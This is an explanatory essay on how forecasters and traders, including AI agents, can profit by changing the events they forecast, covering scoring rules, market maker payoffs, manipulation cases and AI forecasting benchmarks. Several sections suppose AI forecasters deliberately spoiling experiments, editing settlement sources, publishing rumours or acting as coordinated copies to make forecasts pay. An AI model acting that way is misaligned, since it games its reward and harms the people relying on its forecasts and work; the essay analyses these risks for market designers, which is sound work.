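# When forecasting agents can also act to make their forecasts come true

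## What forecasters are rewarded for and how they can change the outcome

A software company wants to know whether a project will meet its deadline, so it opens a prediction market in which staff trade contracts that pay $1 if the project finishes on time and nothing if it finishes late. An engineer on the project buys 200 contracts at 60 cents each, which gives her an $80 profit if the team meets the deadline. She could earn that profit by judging the project well, but also by working through the last weekend or persuading whoever keeps the project tracker to mark an unfinished feature as done. A colleague who bet that the project would be late can profit by reviewing her code slowly.

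Hewlett-Packard, Yahoo! and Google had already tried internal prediction markets by the time Ottaviani and Sørensen (2007) wrote *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets*. The paper gives what they believed was the first formal analysis of outcome manipulation, in which traders act to change the event they have bet on. In their model, every trader with a net bet on a project's success puts some effort into making it succeed, and every trader with a net bet on failure puts some into making it fail. These efforts partly cancel out and are wasted, but they usually don't cancel completely, so a manager who opened the market only to learn the project's chances also changes them.

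The same thing can happen wherever a forecaster is rewarded for being right and can affect events. Examples include a trader on a public exchange and an AI system trained to forecast that also has an email account or can run code.

### Paying for an honest probability

The obvious way to pay a forecaster rewards exaggeration, even when nobody can influence the event. Suppose the fee is $100 times the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Someone who believes the event has a 70% chance of happening expects $58 from saying 70% and $70 from saying 100%, so they will say 100%.

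A proper scoring rule is a payment formula under which a forecaster who cannot affect the event expects the highest payment for reporting the probability they believe. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) write S(p, q) for the score a forecaster expects when they report p but believe q. The rule is proper if S(q, q) ≥ S(p, q) for every p and q, and strictly proper if every report other than q has a lower expected score.

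The Brier score is the best-known example. It charges the squared distance between the forecast and the result, where the result counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. *Designing Informative Securities* (2012) puts it in the form of a payment by multiplying that distance by a constant that sets the stakes. Take a fee of $100, less $100 times the squared distance. A forecast of 0.7 earns $91 if the project finishes on time and $51 if it doesn't. A forecaster who really believes 0.7 therefore expects $79. Reporting 0.9 instead brings the expectation down to $75, and reporting 1 brings it down to $70. The expected charge, before the multiplication by $100, is

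(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term is the penalty for misreporting, which is zero when the forecaster reports honestly. The second is the uncertainty of the event, which no report can reduce.

The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecast of 0.7 scores −0.36 if the event happens and −1.20 if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7 expects to score −0.61 by reporting 0.7 and −0.76 by reporting 0.9. A forecast of 1 scores minus infinity if the event doesn't happen. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that developers already use this rule on a very large scale, because the loss they minimise when they train language models to predict text is the logarithmic score with its sign reversed.

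Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, states these guarantees for a forecaster who is risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about the average payment, and who values money the same whether or not the event happens. An engineer who will lose her bonus if the project is late doesn't quite meet these conditions, even if she does nothing to change when it finishes.

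### Reading a price as a probability

A market produces the same number through trading. If a $1 contract costs 60 cents, a trader who believes the chance is 70% expects to make 10 cents on each one and buys, which pushes the price up. A trader who believes the chance is 50% bets the other way, which pushes it down. The price settles somewhere among the traders' beliefs, and people read 60 cents as 60%, though this is approximate. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model the price is exactly a probability, but they suspect that this depends on the particular attitude to risk they gave their traders. Contracts on public exchanges such as Polymarket and Kalshi typically trade between 1 and 99 cents, according to *2026's elections could test how heavy trading on prediction markets affects races* (Levy, 2026, Associated Press). *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026)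 reports that combined monthly volume on those two exchanges rose from under $5 billion in September 2025 to about $24 billion by April 2026.

An office market with eight traders may go days without anyone willing to take the other side of a bet. Hanson's solution was the market scoring rule, an automated market maker that pays traders for improving the forecast. Anyone may replace the current forecast with their own, and when the result is known, they receive the score of their forecast minus the score of the one they replaced. In the logarithmic version, described in *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning* (2010), if an outcome occurs, a trader who moved its probability from p to p′ receives b × log(p′/p), where b sets the stakes.

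Suppose b is $100 and a trader moves the market from 50% to 70%. If the project finishes on time, she receives 100 × ln(0.7/0.5), or $33.65. If it finishes late, she pays 100 × ln(0.5/0.3), or $51.08. If she believes the probability is 70%, she expects to gain $8.23. If she moved the market to 90% instead, she would expect to lose $7.14. Now suppose a second trader moves the market from 70% to 80% and the project finishes on time. He receives $13.35. The two payments add up to $47.00, the same amount one trader would have received for moving the market directly from 50% to 80%. So the company's bill depends only on the first and last forecasts, however many people trade in between, and from a start of 50% it can never exceed $69.31.

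All this assumes that traders consider only the payoff from their current trade. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026), an experiment in which AI agents traded under the logarithmic rule, includes this condition. A trader who expects to trade again might do better by misleading the others first.

### The assumption that the forecaster cannot affect the event

Every calculation above treated the true probability q as fixed while the forecaster chose what to report. Oesterheld and colleagues make this assumption explicit when they write that proper scoring rules encourage accurate reports "assuming predictions cannot influence outcomes". A forecaster who can change q can also change the second term of the Brier formula, q(1 − q), which is 0.21 for an event with a 70% chance, 0.09 at 90%, and zero when the event is certain to happen or certain not to. The forecaster can still report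 honestly whatever the value of q, but now also gains by making the event more predictable. The size of that gain depends on the stakes and on what the action costs.

A scored forecaster and a contract holder have somewhat different incentives. The engineer with 200 contracts wants the project to succeed, but a forecaster who holds no contracts and cares only about a Brier score would do just as well if the project were certain to fail. Delaying a software project is also generally easier than getting it finished on time.

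A designer also can't assume that people who can influence the outcome will stay out of the market. Chakraborty and Das (2014), in *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly*, observe that some traders can affect the result in elections, sport and software releases, three of the standard successes of prediction markets. A congressional staffer knows more than the public about an upcoming vote partly because the staffer can influence it. I see no way to exclude everyone with influence without also excluding some of the best-informed traders.

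### Three ways to change the outcome

The most direct way to change the outcome is to act on the event itself, as the engineer does when she works the weekend. Chakraborty and Das studied a small case in which two people, Alice and Bob, may trade in turn under a market scoring rule and then each cast a vote. The contract pays the average of the two votes. Once Alice has moved the price above one half, her best vote is yes, whatever Bob does. If Bob trades after her, the price she left determines his vote, regardless of his private information about the candidate. The last price then matches the result perfectly, because Bob set the price and chose his vote together. This ought to worry anyone who vets forecasters by their track records, because a forecaster who fixes outcomes will have an excellent record.

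The second way is measurement tampering, where the trader changes the reading, ranking or report that settles the contract and leaves the underlying event alone, as when someone marks the unfinished feature as done. Dai and colleagues found something similar on Polymarket, in a contract that paid $1 if Bitcoin's price was higher at the end of a five-minute window than at the start. After the contract launched in February 2026, net buying or selling of Bitcoin on Binance, the largest crypto exchange, rose by about 50% in the final ten seconds of each window. In the windows that were nearly even just before the close, about a quarter of the resulting price move disappeared within another ten seconds, whereas a move caused by news about Bitcoin's value would have lasted. The contract was about the price at that instant, which really did change, but a price that traders push for a few seconds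 is a poor measure of what Bitcoin is worth.

The third way needs no action beyond the forecast. A performative forecast is one whose publication changes the probability of the event it describes. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper whose AI system forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Depositors read the forecast and decide whether to withdraw their money. The example assumes they respond so that a forecast of 10% produces a 10% chance of a run and a forecast of 90% produces a 90% chance. Both forecasts are accurate and earn the same expected Brier score, although depositors would care which one was published. Taking away the forecaster's trading account and tools would not prevent this, because the forecast affects the outcome through its readers.

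### Insider trading and price manipulation

Discussions of prediction markets often use "insider trading" to cover trading on either private knowledge of an event or influence over it. Kalshi and Polymarket officials, for instance, told Levy that their insider-trading protections are meant to stop candidates from trading on their own races, although candidates have influence as well as private knowledge. The lawyers Levin, Deegan and colleagues (2026) separate the two in *Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct*. They define informational risk as the use of confidential information by someone who owes a duty to its source, and structural risk as trading on an event that one can influence.

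An insider in the first sense does not change the event. One example is the soldier in the US Justice Department's April 2026 announcement, *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information To Profit*. Prosecutors allege that he bet about $33,000 on Polymarket contracts concerning Venezuela and its president, Nicolás Maduro, while he had classified information about the coming US operation to capture Maduro, and that he made about $410,000. He also helped plan and carry out the operation, so he had at least some influence over it. But the charges concern what he knew and what he did with the money, and nobody has accused him of altering the operation to suit his bets. *DOJ Says the Green Beret's Maduro Contracts Are Swaps* (Tupikova, 2026) reported that the case was still before the court in October, with the two sides disputing whether such contracts legally count as swaps.

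Laws against insider trading may not stop people from betting on outcomes they can influence. According to Levin and colleagues, US commodities law forbids trading on private information only if the trader obtained or used it deceptively, in breach of a duty. An engineer who works through the weekend to win her bet may have deceived nobody. Exchanges can set broader rules than the law does. Kalshi bars anyone with direct or indirect influence over the outcome from trading the contract, according to the CFTC (2026), the US derivatives regulator.

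Price manipulation is trading to move the market price itself, for profit or to influence those who rely on it. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) recounts that politicians have long bet on themselves so that the odds would make them look like winners. To test whether the effect of such bets lasts, Rasooly and Rozzi randomly raised the price by five percentage points, lowered it by five, or left it alone in 817 markets on the platform Manifold. Other traders reversed part of the change, mostly in the first week, but the effect was still visible after 60 days, although many economists had expected traders to undo such bets quickly. The effect faded more in markets with many traders and in those whose question was also listed on another platform. Manifold is small and relies partly on leaderboards and charity donations to motivate its users, so the result may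 not carry over to an exchange where billions of dollars are traded. A second experiment, in markets whose currency converts to US dollars, gave broadly similar results.

A false price can alter the event only if somebody acts on it. *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives*, by Chen, Gao and colleagues, studies traders who try to bring this about because they have a stake in a decision that the market will inform. For example, a rival manager might sell contracts until a project looks doomed, hoping that the board will cancel it, which would change the outcome as well as the price.

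### The order of work for a designer

The designer first lists the ways of influence: who can act on the event, who can affect the settlement source (the named data, document or authority that decides how a contract pays out), and who will read the forecast and respond to it. For the software project, these are the engineers, the keeper of the tracker and the managers who watch the price. If the forecaster is an AI, the list has to include whatever its tools can reach. The designer then calculates what each of them could gain, net of the cost of acting. The designer needs both the list and the calculation to choose sensibly between removing a way of influence, for example by settling on a customer's acceptance of the software instead of the tracker, and limiting what anyone can earn from it. Last, the designer tests whether the change worked.

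The Bitcoin contract went through roughly this sequence, but only after months of trading. Dai and colleagues identified the late push and estimated how much the likely manipulators had made from it. In August 2026 Polymarket began to settle the contract on an average price, soon taken over the final 60 seconds, so that a push in the last ten seconds moved the settlement price by only a sixth as much. When the researchers looked again, they found that the wallets they had identified as manipulators made $7.4 million in the 79 days before the switch and $8,000 in the 79 days after it. Some of that fall was bound to happen, because the researchers had picked those wallets for their earlier winnings. Better evidence that the change worked is that the remaining late pushes no longer won more often than chance movements in ordinary windows, and that traders did not appear to be spreading their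 pushes across the full minute instead.

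## What AI forecasters and traders can do now

In late 2026, the participants in a new prediction market or forecasting tournament are likely to include AI systems, and the best of these probably forecast ordinary questions about as well as the best people do. Many of these systems can also browse the web, run code or trade from an account. There is much better evidence about how well they forecast than about what they might do to make a forecast come true.

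### Accuracy against expert forecasters

ForecastBench is a continuously updated test that compares AI forecasters with a group of superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Some of its questions come from platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus, and the rest from data series such as stock prices. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (October 2025), the best model, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters. Lower scores are better. The institute, which runs the test, projected that AI would match the superforecasters in late 2026.

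AI models likely reached parity with superforecasters slightly earlier than expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, lists systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind whose accuracy is statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on the questions taken from prediction platforms.

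But the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, so the institute has to extrapolate how they would have done on later questions. Good Judgment, a company that supplies superforecasters' forecasts to clients, published a reply called *Not So Fast*. It adds that these superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas the company's own forecasters discuss and revise theirs. The company also suspects that AI systems are copying the market. ForecastBench shows forecasters the market prices, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices.

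When forecasters can see a market price, it is hard for them to do better than copy it. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, examined the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by 11 August. Among those with enough resolved market questions, 442 scored worse than the price they saw, and none reliably beat it after correction for the number of comparisons. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median both came close. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, found a similar pattern with an AI agent that searches the web and keeps a running summary of the evidence. Murphy used the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 50. On 400 past ForecastBench items, the agent scored 73.3. A baseline that used the market price where there was one, and historical frequencies elsewhere, scored 69.9. On the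 market questions alone, the agent scored 83.8 and the baseline 81.5, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

If someone manipulates a market price, an AI forecaster that relies on that price repeats the distortion. ForecastBench takes some of its questions from Manifold, where the price changes that Rasooly and Rozzi made were slow to fade.

Metaculus's tournaments avoid the problem of the old human baseline because each season ten professional forecasters answer some of the same questions as the bots, which cannot see their answers. In the spring 2026 tournament, 173 bots forecast on 297 questions, and the professionals answered 99 of them. A team of the ten best bots finished 1.25 points per question behind the professionals, compared with 20.03 points over 93 questions in the second quarter of 2025. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 1 December 2026) reports a latest gap of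 0.26 points, far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

People and bots also compete directly in the Metaculus Cup. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August 2026 a bot was first and AI agents held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with one of the AI forecasting companies that enter the Cup.

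AI forecasters have weaknesses that a designer can check for. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) describe them as competitive with experts but prone to contradict themselves across related questions, for example by giving a candidate a better chance of winning by five points than by one. They trained a second model to reconcile the answers of a GPT-5.1 forecaster. On 1,587 test questions, this removed 82% to 90% of the inconsistency, depending on the measure, and improved the Brier score by 9%. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reports that experts still rate AI below top superforecasters on conditional questions, and that both human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated progress in AI itself. In summer 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year.

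### Automated trading

Polymarket's trades settle on a public blockchain, so outsiders can estimate how many of them come from software. *How much of Polymarket is bots?* (2026), by the blockchain data company Bitquery, covers 1.65 billion trades made by 2.3 million wallets (trading accounts) between September 2025 and August 2026. It counts a wallet as automated if the wallet placed orders in all 24 hours of at least one day and its median gap between orders that month was under a minute. These wallets were 0.5% of the total, but they placed 63% of the trades and accounted for 28% of the money traded. In August 2026, almost half of the money traded had an automated wallet on at least one side.

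Estimates of how much trading is automated depend heavily on the definition. When Bitquery timed completed trades instead of orders, the share of money it classed as automated rose from 28% to 44%, though that looser test may catch people whose large orders filled while they slept. BeInCrypto's *100,000 Polymarket Accounts Booked Four-Figure Losses Since 2025, Bloomberg Finds* relays a much higher estimate, with bots making up 5% of wallets and 75% of volume. None of these figures shows how many of the programs use a language model, since a short conventional script can also trade all night. There is no equivalent count for Kalshi because the exchange does not release this kind of user data, according to the Pew Research Center's *What we know about the typical Polymarket user*.

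Automated trading is most common in contracts that are close to settling. The wallets Bitquery identified as automated accounted for 55% of the money traded in the last 15 minutes before settlement, but only 16% of the money traded more than a week ahead. A company running a market on next year's product launch may therefore see fewer bots than these totals suggest, although better AI forecasters could change that.

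Most automated traders do not seem to be making money. Bitquery looked at markets that opened and settled during nine days in August and found that 34% of automated wallets finished ahead after fees, compared with 38% of the others. As a group, the automated wallets lost slightly even before fees. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) reports a startup founder's claim that an AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Both could easily be true, since Bitquery's figures cover both crude scripts and sophisticated systems, and founders whose systems lost money have less reason to talk about it. A designer worried about manipulation should still plan for the few capable systems, because one participant is enough to change an outcome.

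*Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) simulated a market in which language models traded on an event whose true probability was known. The models committed 75% of their wealth to a contract that settled in four days, but only 17% to one that settled in two years, because they could earn more elsewhere. When the market paid interest on positions, they committed 62% to the two-year contract. The price stayed fairly accurate, with the longer wait adding a bias of only 0.72 percentage points. Traders this sensitive to returns might also respond to the profit they could make by changing an event, although the experiment didn't test that.

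### Platforms that admit AI agents

Polymarket lets programs place bets through an API in the same markets that people use through the website. Metaculus invites bots and offers their makers $50,000 in prizes in the spring tournament.

In September 2026, the investing app Public began letting customers' AI agents trade Kalshi's contracts. A customer describes a strategy, the agent turns it into fixed rules, and the customer approves them before any trade (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up*). Public's software then stops the agent from trading outside those rules, which is a real safeguard against improvising. But someone who writes their own program to trade on Polymarket decides what else the program can do, including whether it has an email account.

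### Abilities that could change an outcome

The clearest evidence of AI systems acting on the thing they forecast comes from machine-learning research. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, October 2026), three models proposed 288 changes to machine-learning programs, wrote the code and ran the training. They were told to improve the score in half of the cases and worsen it in the other half. Five models, including those three, then predicted how much each change would move the score. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right for 82% of the changes.

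Nobody rewarded the models for accurate predictions, and they showed no sign of favouring their own ideas. But if a company rewarded an agent for accurate forecasts of experiments that the agent also runs, the agent could forecast a poor result and then produce one. Spoiling an experiment takes little effort. Bansal and colleagues describe one kind of failure in which a model set its own time limit, stopped before training had finished and fell back on a trivial answer. A manager would have trouble telling a deliberate failure of this kind from an ordinary one.

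AI systems can also operate accounts and websites. Public's agents have been able to trade from customers' accounts since September 2026. The bot that won Metaculus's spring tournament takes screenshots of the web pages that will settle its questions and can process them with a browser-control tool, according to its maker. It only needs to read those pages, but anyone can edit some settlement sources, such as Wikipedia, which ForecastBench uses to generate some of its questions.

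A designer can assume that an AI forecaster is able to write and publish text. Metaculus's own bots write out a scenario for each answer before giving a probability, and a note on Bitquery's 2026 report attributes the report to its research team "with AI tools". An AI forecaster could use the same ability to publish a rumour about a bank or flood a public consultation with comments.

Forecasting tournaments and trading records do not measure how well AI agents can persuade or hire people, so these abilities are harder to judge. A capable agent that can write messages and spend money from an account could probably offer someone a fee for a task, but this is an inference from its separate abilities.

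### The lack of a documented case

None of this research documents an AI system changing a real event on which it had bet or made a forecast. The closest result comes from a simulated asset market in which forecasts determined the price. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, put six AI agents in each market and paid each agent for predicting the price accurately. The price in each period was

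(average forecast of the next price + 3) / 1.05,

where 3 is the average dividend and 1.05 reflects an interest rate of 5%. The asset was worth 60, and if all six agents forecast 60 the price was exactly 60. But if all six kept forecasting 100, the price would be about 98, and each would earn roughly 1,204 out of a possible 1,300. They would be badly wrong about the asset's value and still collect over 90% of the maximum payment, because their forecasts had pulled the price towards 100.

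Saxena and colleagues tested 15 models. Some produced bubbles in which the price stayed above 300, five times the asset's value of 60, for at least three periods. When the most advanced models traded with copies of themselves, the price settled near 60, but they began to follow trends when other agents in the market did. One of them, Gemini-3-Flash, seemed to reason about what the others would do, and it increased its profits while making the price more volatile. The instructions told the agents that higher forecasts raise demand, so they had a reason to expect their forecasts to have some effect on the price. But the study does not show that any agent tried to move the price to make an earlier forecast correct.

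A real case could also go unnoticed. Some traders pushed the price of Bitcoin just before Polymarket's five-minute contracts settled. Dai and colleagues show that by March 2026 these contracts and their longer versions were drawing roughly $30 million a day in bets on Bitcoin alone, so there was plenty to gain. The traders may well have used software, since much of the last-minute trading is automated, but trading records can't show whether a language model or a person thought of the scheme. They would reveal even less about an agent that bought contracts through one account and then emailed the official whose decision settled them.

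### How AI participants differ from human traders

A person can get around a limit on bet size by opening several accounts, but has to run them all, whereas a program can run hundreds. If an exchange allows $1,000 per account, somebody with 50 accounts can stake $50,000 on an event they intend to change. The number of wallets on Polymarket is already a poor guide to the number of traders because, as *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) points out, one person may use several wallets and several people may share one. Fortune (2025) reported that Columbia University researchers estimated that fictitious trades made up 45% of Polymarket's sports trading, and noted how easily one trader can create and control many pseudonymous wallets.

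Fast trading also makes abuse harder to stop. One wallet in Bitquery's data made 5.7 million trades in about 188,000 markets, typically a second or two apart. A compliance officer who reviews unusual trades the next morning might catch an engineer betting on her own project, but a five-minute contract will have paid out before the officer sees the first alert.

Many AI participants may also be running the same model. Metaculus entered 65 bots of its own in the spring tournament, all with the same prompt and many with closely related models. They may make the same mistakes and the same decisions about whether to interfere with the outcomes they forecast. If 65 engineers were offered a profitable way to sabotage a project, a few would probably refuse and one might report it, but a designer has much less reason to expect that from any of 65 copies of one model.

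Responsibility is also less clear when an AI agent acts to win a bet. If the engineer marks an unfinished feature as done, her employer knows whom to question. If an agent does it, the person who gave it the goal may never have suggested the method, and the company that built the trading software may never have seen the instruction. Bitquery could identify wallets whose trading looked automated, but not who had written the programs or who was taking the profits.

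## Calculating whether it pays to act on the outcome

Once a designer knows which people and programs can influence an event, the next step is to calculate which of them would profit from doing so. The calculation takes one line for a trader who already holds contracts. It is longer when the trader's own purchase moves the price, and longer still when several traders can act.

### The break-even condition

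Suppose a trader holds x contracts that each pay $1 if an event happens. Some action would raise the event's probability by d, at a cost of c. The action adds x × d to the expected payout, so a trader who cares only about average profit gains by acting when

x × d > c.

Suppose the engineer with 200 contracts on her project meeting its deadline could raise the chance from 60% to 75% by working the last weekend. She makes $80 if the project is on time, but working would raise her expected payout by only 200 × $0.15, or $30, because she might well have won anyway. Few engineers would give up a weekend for $30. With 20,000 contracts, the expected gain would be $3,000. The price she paid for the contracts doesn't matter, since that money is gone whether she works or not. A colleague who bet on failure can do the same calculation for lowering the probability.

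Strictly, d is the change in the probability that the contract pays, so the condition also covers tampering with the measurement. This matters for the Paris temperature bets in the next section.

*Manipulation, Informed Trading, and Regulation in Leveraged Event-Linked Markets* (Nechepurenko, 2026) states the same condition but splits the cost into three parts: the direct cost of the action; the cost of being caught and punished, weighted by its probability; and the cost of trading, including the trader's own effect on the price. *Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities* (Macey and Enriques, 2026) gives figures from a recent case, in which the former US congressman George Santos traded a Kalshi contract on whether he would attend the 2026 State of the Union address while posting misleading messages about his plans. In July 2026, the CFTC ordered him to hand over $17,569.98 and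 pay a $17,500 fine, and barred him from trading for three years.

If the first figure was his whole profit, the fine roughly doubled what he had to pay back. Counting only those payments, a trader who expected the same terms would break even with a 50% chance of getting caught, and would profit on average if the chance were lower. Legal fees, embarrassment and the trading ban make getting caught worse for a public figure, but they would do much less to deter someone who runs a program through an anonymous wallet and can easily open another.

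The wording of a contract affects both d and c. Macey and Enriques observe that narrow events are easier to control. A pitcher can decide whether the next pitch is a ball or a strike, but one player can hardly decide a baseball team's season. A deliberately bad pitch also looks like an ordinary one, so the expected penalty is low. By contrast, few people can rig the result of a reality show, and rigging it is relatively easy to detect. The Bitcoin traders whom Dai and colleagues studied behaved much in line with the condition. The late jump in trading was about 3.9 times as large in windows that were nearly even just before the close, where a push was most likely to change the result. The windows with the largest late pushes were also disproportionately at night and on weekends, when a given amount of money moves the price further.

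Hanson doubts that profitable sabotage is common. The blog post *Market Sabotage is Rare* points out that anyone can bet against a company's shares and then damage the company, but this almost never happens. In 2002 a systems administrator bet on a fall in PaineWebber's share price and then planted a destructive program in its computers. He lost money and was caught. In 2010 someone who had bet against a European company poisoned its chief executive. The executive survived, and the attacker was caught. The most nearly successful cases in the post are ransomware attacks and data thefts by attackers who had first sold the victim's shares. Prediction markets usually have much less money at stake, so Hanson expects a substantial risk only where the event is far easier to influence than a company's value.

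That is a fair summary of the known cases, though they would not include a saboteur who succeeded undetected. The exception is also large. Burning down a factory might move a big company's share price by a few per cent, while a pitcher who deliberately throws a ball instead of a strike can turn an even chance into near certainty. A bet on the pitch can therefore produce the same gain as a position in the shares with a small fraction of the money.

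Borrowing lets a trader hold a larger position without necessarily making the action more expensive. Suppose an action costs $500 whatever the size of the bet and raises the probability by ten percentage points. A trader with 1,000 contracts would expect to gain only $100 from acting, which is less than the cost, but one who borrows enough to hold more than 5,000 would expect to profit. Nechepurenko proves this for fixed costs and shows that it can reverse if a larger position attracts more scrutiny or costs more to build. Beyond some size, each extra contract then adds more to c than to x × d. The section on trading limits explains how the same arithmetic can be used to limit positions. In practice, d and the chance of detection are hard to estimate, and Nechepurenko deliberately gives no figures for them. The model also takes prices as given, so it leaves out market makers who withdraw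 when they suspect that somebody controls the event.

### What a market scoring rule pays for changing the event

A trader who faces an automated market maker decides how large a position to take and how to act on the outcome together. Suppose a company runs a market on whether its website will go down on Friday, and the price is 2%. An engineer with the right passwords could raise the chance of an outage to 90%. How much should she expect to make?

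Under the logarithmic rule, moving the price from p to q pays b × ln(q/p) if the event happens and b × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) if it doesn't, where b sets the stakes. If she has also made q the true probability, she receives the first amount with probability q and the second with probability 1 − q. Her expected gain is therefore

b × [q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))].

The expression in brackets is the relative entropy of q from p, a standard measure of how far one probability is from another. It is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. Because the rule is proper, she can't do better by moving the price to anything other than q. If she made the true probability q but moved the price to r, her expected profit would be lower by b times the relative entropy of q from r.

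With b = $1,000, p = 0.02 and q = 0.9, she gains 1,000 × ln(45), or about $3,807, if the site goes down. If it stays up, she loses about $2,282. On average she makes 0.9 × $3,807 − 0.1 × $2,282, or about $3,198. Causing the outage pays if it costs her less than that, counting the risk of losing her job.

She buys 6,089 contracts for $2,282, an average of about 37 cents each. The simple condition then applies to what she does next. Raising the probability from 2% to 90% adds 6,089 × 0.88, or about $5,358, to the value of her contracts, which is more than the $3,198 she expected from the whole plan. If she didn't go ahead, her contracts would be worth about 2 cents each. So a penalty that would have deterred her before she bought may not stop her if the company announces it afterward. She could avoid the loss by selling the contracts back, as long as the price hadn't fallen.

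A trader with only a little influence over the outcome earns very little from it under this rule. In a market at 50% with the same stakes, a trader who can raise the probability to 51% expects to make about 20 cents. Raising it to 60% brings $20, and raising it to 90% brings $368. For a small change d from a starting probability p, the expected gain is roughly b × d²/(2p(1 − p)), so it grows with the square of the change. A designer can therefore worry less about a thousand employees who each have a slight effect on a project than about the one who can cancel it. The exception is a group that acts together, such as many copies of one AI model.

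The gain also depends on what other traders expect. If they suspect that someone will take the site down and have already bid the price up to 20%, the engineer's expected gain falls from $3,198 to $1,146.

### The same payment for finding out and for causing

Now suppose a security analyst at the same company discovers that hackers plan to attack the website on Friday. She had nothing to do with the plan. She concludes that the chance of an outage is 90%, moves the price from 2% to 90%, and expects to make $3,198.

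The market pays the same amount to the analyst who learned that the probability was 90% and the engineer who made it 90%. It is meant to reward what the analyst did. *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2022) proves that a trader's expected reward under this kind of rule equals the amount of information the trader reveals, measured by how much it reduces uncertainty about the event. The engineer's trade also reveals information, in her case about her own plans.

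Switching to another proper scoring rule changes the amounts, but both women would still expect the same payment. With the Brier score and stakes of $1,000, each would expect 1,000 × (q − p)², or $774. The payment depends only on the old price, the new price and the result, which are the same for both. The analyst spent time on research, while the engineer risked her job. A designer who wants to pay only one of them needs a fact from outside the trading record, such as who had the passwords, or a payment that also accounts for the harm, which a later section covers.

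Theorists set the engineer's case aside long ago. In a 1956 paper, McCarthy explicitly assumed that neither the forecaster nor the client can influence the event (quoted in Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025, *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*).

### Making events predictable or making them surprising

Under many scoring rules, not only the Brier score, a forecaster who works alone, with no market price to beat, gains by making events more predictable. Oesterheld and colleagues give a general form in which every proper scoring rule comes from a convex function G, meaning one whose graph curves upwards. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) interprets G(q) as the highest score a forecaster can expect when the true probability is q. A convex function is highest at one end of its range, so a forecaster who can move q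 does best by making the event either certain or impossible. Under the Brier and logarithmic scores, both outcomes are equally good.

A market scoring rule subtracts the score of the old forecast. This changes which outcome the trader wants, because the old forecast scores lowest when something happens that the market thought unlikely. The table below uses the website market, with a starting probability of 2% and logarithmic payments scaled by $1,000, assuming both people forecast honestly after acting.

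| What the forecaster or trader brings about | Lone forecaster's expected score | Trader's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; the chance of an outage stays at 2% | −$98 | $0 |
| A 90% chance of an outage | −$325 | $3,198 |
| A certain outage | $0 | $3,912 |
| No outage, for certain | $0 | $20 |

The lone forecaster can gain $98 either by making the outage certain or by ruling it out. The chance of an outage is only 2%, so ruling it out is probably much less work. This forecaster might therefore do something useful and fix the servers, unlike one who could delay a software project. The trader earns $20 for fixing the servers and nearly 200 times as much for taking the site down. Raising the chance of an outage to 90% would leave the lone forecaster worse off, because the outcome would be harder to predict than it was at 2%.

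A milder preference for predictable events appears when forecasters can choose their questions. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) shows that a forecaster with an average Brier score of 0.09 should skip every question whose true probability lies between 10% and 90%, even when they know that probability exactly, because answering would worsen their expected score. A forecaster who can't skip these questions but can affect the events has a reason to make the outcomes more predictable.

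The incentive changes again if a forecast can't be revised once submitted. Under the $100 Brier payment, a forecast of 70% earns $40 more if the event happens than if it doesn't. The forecaster then has the same incentive as someone holding 40 contracts on the event, and gains an expected $4 from an action that raises its probability by ten percentage points. A forecaster who submitted 2% has the same incentive as someone holding 96 contracts against the event. Allowing revisions removes this incentive, but the forecaster still gains from making the outcome more certain.

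Tournament organisers can unintentionally give lone forecasters incentives close to a trader's. Sempere and Lawsen describe competitions that score forecasters by the difference between their Brier score and the crowd's. If the crowd says p and the forecaster makes the true probability q, the expected advantage from honest reporting is (q − p)². With the crowd at 5%, ensuring that the event doesn't happen gives an advantage of 0.0025, while ensuring that it does gives 0.9025. Contestants who can affect events should not get a bonus for surprising the crowd, although relative scores do usefully stop people from looking skilled by answering only easy questions.

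### Traders who push in opposite directions

In the office market that Ottaviani and Sørensen model, traders push the project towards the outcomes they bet on, and their efforts partly cancel out. The net effect depends on the traders' beliefs and their cost of effort.

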